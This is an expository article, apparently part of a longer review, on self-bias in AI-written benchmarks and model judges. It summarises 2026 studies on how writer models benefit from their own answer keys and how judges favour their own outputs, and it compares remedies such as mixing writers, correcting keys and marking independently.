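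The researchers repeated the experiment with open questions to a chatbot. Gemini and Claude hardly favoured themselves in English and Korean, but in Bemba Gemini's bias reached −0.39 and Claude's reached −0.18. GPT's bias was about −0.2 in all three languages, so fluency doesn't explain the bias in every case.

### When a judge marks its own answers

Marking by models is far more common than test-writing by models, and researchers have studied its bias for longer. The difficulty is that a judge may rank its own answer first because the answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, gets round this by comparing several judges' marks for the same answer:

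bias = (mark from the model's own judge) − (average mark from the other judges)

If a model gives its own answer 4.5 out of 5 and the other models give it 4.0 on average, the bias is 0.5. Comparing scores for the same answer controls for its quality, but not for how strict the judge is. In *Re-Search* (2026), Gemma-4-31B rated its own family's model 1.51 points higher than the other two judges did. It also rated the other models 1.21 points higher than those judges did, so most of the gap was general leniency and only 0.30 was favouritism. Favouritism ranged from 0.17 to 0.33 points across the study's three judges.

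Familiar wording is one suspected reason that judge models favour their own outputs. Judges tend to give higher marks to text they can easily predict, and a model can usually predict its own output well. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, judges still clearly favoured their own on programming tasks but hardly at all on health questions. The preference was stronger for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

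If predictability matters, replacing the judge with another company's model may not help much, because models trained on similar data write alike. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) raises this concern about feedback on students' work, where models overrated their own comments and underrated those of teaching assistants. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data on models choosing between texts by people and texts by models. It found that the models shared a preference for model-written text, but it detected no additional preference for the judge's own. A second judge model can therefore correct for the first model's preference for its own text and still leave people's answers at a disadvantage.

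Where only models compete, combining judges is a reasonable safeguard against a judge favoring its own model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges and recorded the lower of their two scores for each example. On one measure, each judge gave its own model five or six points more than the other judge did. Both judges still produced the same ranking, and taking the lower score meant that neither could raise its own model's result alone.

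### Correcting keys and mixing writers

Yuan and colleagues tried a remedy for each cause of self-bias. They showed each writer model the topic lists of all the others to broaden the topics. They had a randomly chosen model reword each question to mix the styles, a step called cross-paraphrasing. To correct the keys, they showed the writer model the other models' answers and reasoning and had it decide on the key again. Finally, they combined questions from several writer models into one test of the same size.

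| Version of the test | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One writer, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Shared topics | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Cross-paraphrasing | 0.107 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.68 |
| Key correction | 0.111 | 0.83 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| All three, writers mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
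| All three, writers weighted | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

*From Yuan and colleagues. The correlation is between models' scores on the model-written test and on the human-written one. The starting figures differ from those above because this experiment drew its models at random from a larger group.*

Key correction addressed the largest cause of self-bias, but in mathematics it cut that bias by only 8%, less than cross-paraphrasing did. The original writer still made the final decision on each key, and many mistakes remained. With the remedies in place, the share of keys that o3-mini, again the judge, rated correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

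Mixing questions from several models brought nearly all of the improvement, largely because each model then wrote a smaller share of the test. A model that wrote a third of the questions can gain only on that third, so a self-bias of 0.100 should shrink to about 0.033. The measured value was 0.031 with three writers and 0.008 with seven. But mixing leaves the wrong answers in the key. A model that wrote none of the questions still loses points when its correct answers contradict the key, while each writer can still gain points on the few questions where the key contains its own mistakes.

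The weighting gives more influence to tests whose scores agree with the rest. It starts with equal weights and averages each model's scores across all the tests. Each test's new weight is the correlation between its scores and those averages, and the calculation repeats with the new weights until they settle. With three writers, self-bias was hardly lower than with equal weights (0.030 instead of 0.031), but with seven it fell from 0.008 to 0.005. Because the weights depend on agreement with the majority, a sound test would get little weight if it disagreed with several tests that shared a fault.

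Across three subjects and two ways of drafting questions, the full set of remedies raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It also used about 30% more tokens.

For translation, Xu and colleagues tested a filter meant to make the texts more varied. They kept the 50 of each model's 200 texts that least resembled its other texts, and compared them with 50 chosen at random. When MetricX-QE scored the translations, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.207 to −0.170, GPT's from −0.240 to −0.195, and Claude's from −0.053 to slightly above zero. When the models that wrote the texts scored the translations themselves, Claude's bias barely changed, from −0.616 to −0.600, and GPT's did not improve. The filter helps modestly at best, and it discards three-quarters of the texts.

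Independent marking worked better for two of the three models. Replacing the test writer's own marks with MetricX-QE's removed about five-sixths of Claude's bias and half of Gemini's, but only a fifth of GPT's. Another solution is to exclude the models that write the tests from the ranking. When the three models tested weaker open models instead of one another, they all ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third.

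### Where running the code decides

For computer programs, a test maker can replace the judge by running the code. von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, used this to build a security test almost entirely with models:

1. GPT-5 specifies a small web service, and four models from different companies write programs for it.
2. GPT-5 writes tests of whether the service works, runs them on the programs, and revises the tests or the programs when a test fails.
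3. It looks for security weaknesses and writes an attack for each one.
4. It makes a second version of a program with the weakness repaired or added. The attack stays only if it succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on the safe one.

The finished test has 40 such services. Each took about two hours and $4 to generate. A person needed about 15 minutes to check each one, compared with three hours to write one by hand.

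To check for self-bias, von Arx and colleagues built another 40 services with entirely different models, led by Gemini 3 Pro. They then took six models that had helped with neither set, plotted their scores on one set against their scores on the other, and fitted a line to show how much harder one set was for these models. If models had an advantage on the set they helped build, GPT-5 and its helper models would fall on one side of the line, and Gemini 3 Pro and its helper models would fall on the other. Neither group did so consistently. The two sets also ranked the models very similarly, with correlations of 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was also secure.

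This is good evidence against a large self-bias, but six control models give only a rough line. Some of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also from the same model families as the writers. If a whole family shares an advantage, the line includes part of it, and the writers look more neutral than they are.

Running the code doesn't guarantee that a model's tests check for the right behaviour. The team therefore had the pipeline write new tests for 28 services that already had expert-written ones. The two sets of functional tests agreed on 81% of the programs. Where they disagreed most, the researchers found two faulty expert tests and two ambiguous specifications. The new attacks flagged security flaws in more than twice as many programs as the experts' attacks did, and a manual review found only one unsound attack among 71. But the new attacks missed 164 programs that the experts'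 attacks had caught, mostly because they did not look for passwords stored as plain text. A model that tends to store passwords this way could gain from such a gap in tests it wrote, because they would not penalise it even though the score comes from running the code.

In two other benchmarks, the model that writes the test cases doesn't supply the answer key. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a software version satisfies a stated requirement. Claude, GPT and Gemini each proposed hard cases, and the researchers discarded the models' answers. They used two independently written programs to produce the key and kept a case only if both programs agreed. No model did significantly better on cases proposed by its own model family.

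In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a Kimi model wrote patients' notes from structured records, and those records determined the correct answers. When a GPT model rewrote the notes, Kimi did no worse relative to the other models, and GPT-5.3 did no better. That experiment tests only the effect of style, which was the smallest cause in Yuan and colleagues' results.

### Replications in 2026, and questions that are easier for everyone

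The clearest recent case of self-bias comes from *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests judge models. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations in which one assistant makes a single planned mistake, such as contradicting itself. A judge model earns a point only if it picks the better conversation and identifies the mistake's location and type. When the researchers repeated the process with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models kept nearly the same order.

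The size of GPT-5.5's fall is uncertain, because the new set had only 107 usable pairs and the models from third to ninth place had been close together. Opus's rise is harder to explain by chance, because it had to pass models that were well ahead of it. The answer key is the mistake that the writer model was told to make. Other models checked that the mistake was present, but only after seeing the intended answer. A writer model may well recognise its own idea of, for example, a disorganised reply more easily than other models do.

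Most other studies compare a model's score on its own questions with its score on everyone else's, which can mislead if some writers write easier questions. On *PolicyLLM* (2026), a test about public policy, GPT-4o did 7% better on its own questions and Claude 15% worse. But Llama 4, which wrote none of the questions, scored from 82% to 89% depending on the writer. Much of GPT-4o's apparent advantage could therefore come from its questions being easier.

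The same problem affects Chen and Liu's figures. Gemini scored 70% on its own cases and 84% on those by Claude and GPT, the only significant difference in the study. If Gemini's cases were the hardest, they would also lower the other models' scores on cases those models had not written, so the models would tend to score higher on their own. All five other models did score higher on their own family's cases, by 3 to 10 points. Gemini writing the hardest cases could therefore explain the results without any self-bias.

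*PADMÉ* (2026), a test of models that evaluate AI agents, compares evaluators' accuracy on pairs of agent runs they generated themselves with their accuracy on other pairs. The evaluator gpt-oss-120b was 9 points more accurate on its own pairs, while Nemotron was 16 points less accurate on its own. Much of both gaps is explained by difficulty, because all 25 evaluators together averaged 75% on gpt-oss-120b's pairs and 65% on Nemotron's, though difficulty probably doesn't explain all of Nemotron's gap.

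A better method estimates each model's ability and the difficulty of each writer's questions together, then tests whether models do better than expected on their own family's questions. *DevBench* (2026) did this for programming tasks written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and found no significant family advantage. The three writers' tasks also ranked models similarly, with correlations of at least 0.91. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compared each family's accuracy on its own test with that of all other models, without subtracting the family's usual lead or deficit. The difference was close to zero, but a weak family with a strong self-bias could produce the same result.

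Averages can also hide large effects on single models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on live software tools, models scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks written by their own family, but the differences for individual models ranged from +28 to −19. Second-placed GLM-5.1 completed 72% of its family's tasks in all three attempts but only 46% of the others. Without its family's tasks, it would have been level with the third-placed model. GLM's tasks may have been easier for every model, but a reader comparing those two models should still use the 46% figure.

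*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, with six to eight writer models, ten to twelve evaluated models and nearly 17,000 questions. Family effects were usually modest and not always positive. Models that answered questions well were only somewhat better at writing them (a correlation of 0.37).

Taken with the 2025 results, these studies suggest that self-bias occurs in some cases but not all. It was largest where the writer model also decided what counted as correct, as in the translation study and *RankJudge*. An answer key from an outside source removes the advantage a model gets from repeating its own mistakes, and outside marking removes the judge's favouritism. The writer model still chooses the questions, though, so a test maker still needs questions from other writers.

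### Filtering a test that a model wrote

Letting one model both write and filter a test does not make its self-bias and its own-vote penalty cancel out. The model with 80 correct keys, for example, scored 96 on its own test, so a filter that kept only the questions it failed would leave four. On all four, the model had written a wrong key and then changed its answer. The filtered test would have no sound questions, and the model would score zero on it.

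Using the rival as the filter gives a different bad result. The rival failed 28 questions, 8 with a correct key and all 20 with a wrong one. The writer model scores 24 out of 28 on these, or 86%, and two-thirds of its points come from repeating its own mistakes, compared with a sixth in the full test. The filter has concentrated the wrong keys, as the ImageNet filters did, and the writer model's advantage on this test comes from those keys. A low overall score can hide this by making the test look hard. Zheng and colleagues found that writers with more invalid questions also produced questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones.

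FACTS Parametric had people check every question that survived the filter, which is the right stage for human checking. In the invented example, that check would remove the 20 questions with wrong keys and leave eight sound ones. The writer model would answer all eight correctly and the rival none, because the filter kept only questions the rival got wrong. The comparison between the two models would therefore still be unfair. A fair one needs a filter model that is not in the ranking and questions that neither model wrote.

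The studies of self-bias do not show how large these combined effects are in practice. In *PADMÉ*, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron both generated and filtered the material, and their results went in opposite directions. Chen and Liu asked their writer models for difficult cases but did not filter them by model failure. A direct experiment would separately filter one set of model-written questions with the writer model and with an unrelated model. People would then write answer keys for both versions without seeing the model's answers. Scoring the same models against the original and corrected keys would show how much of the writer's advantage the filter removed and how much it only hid.
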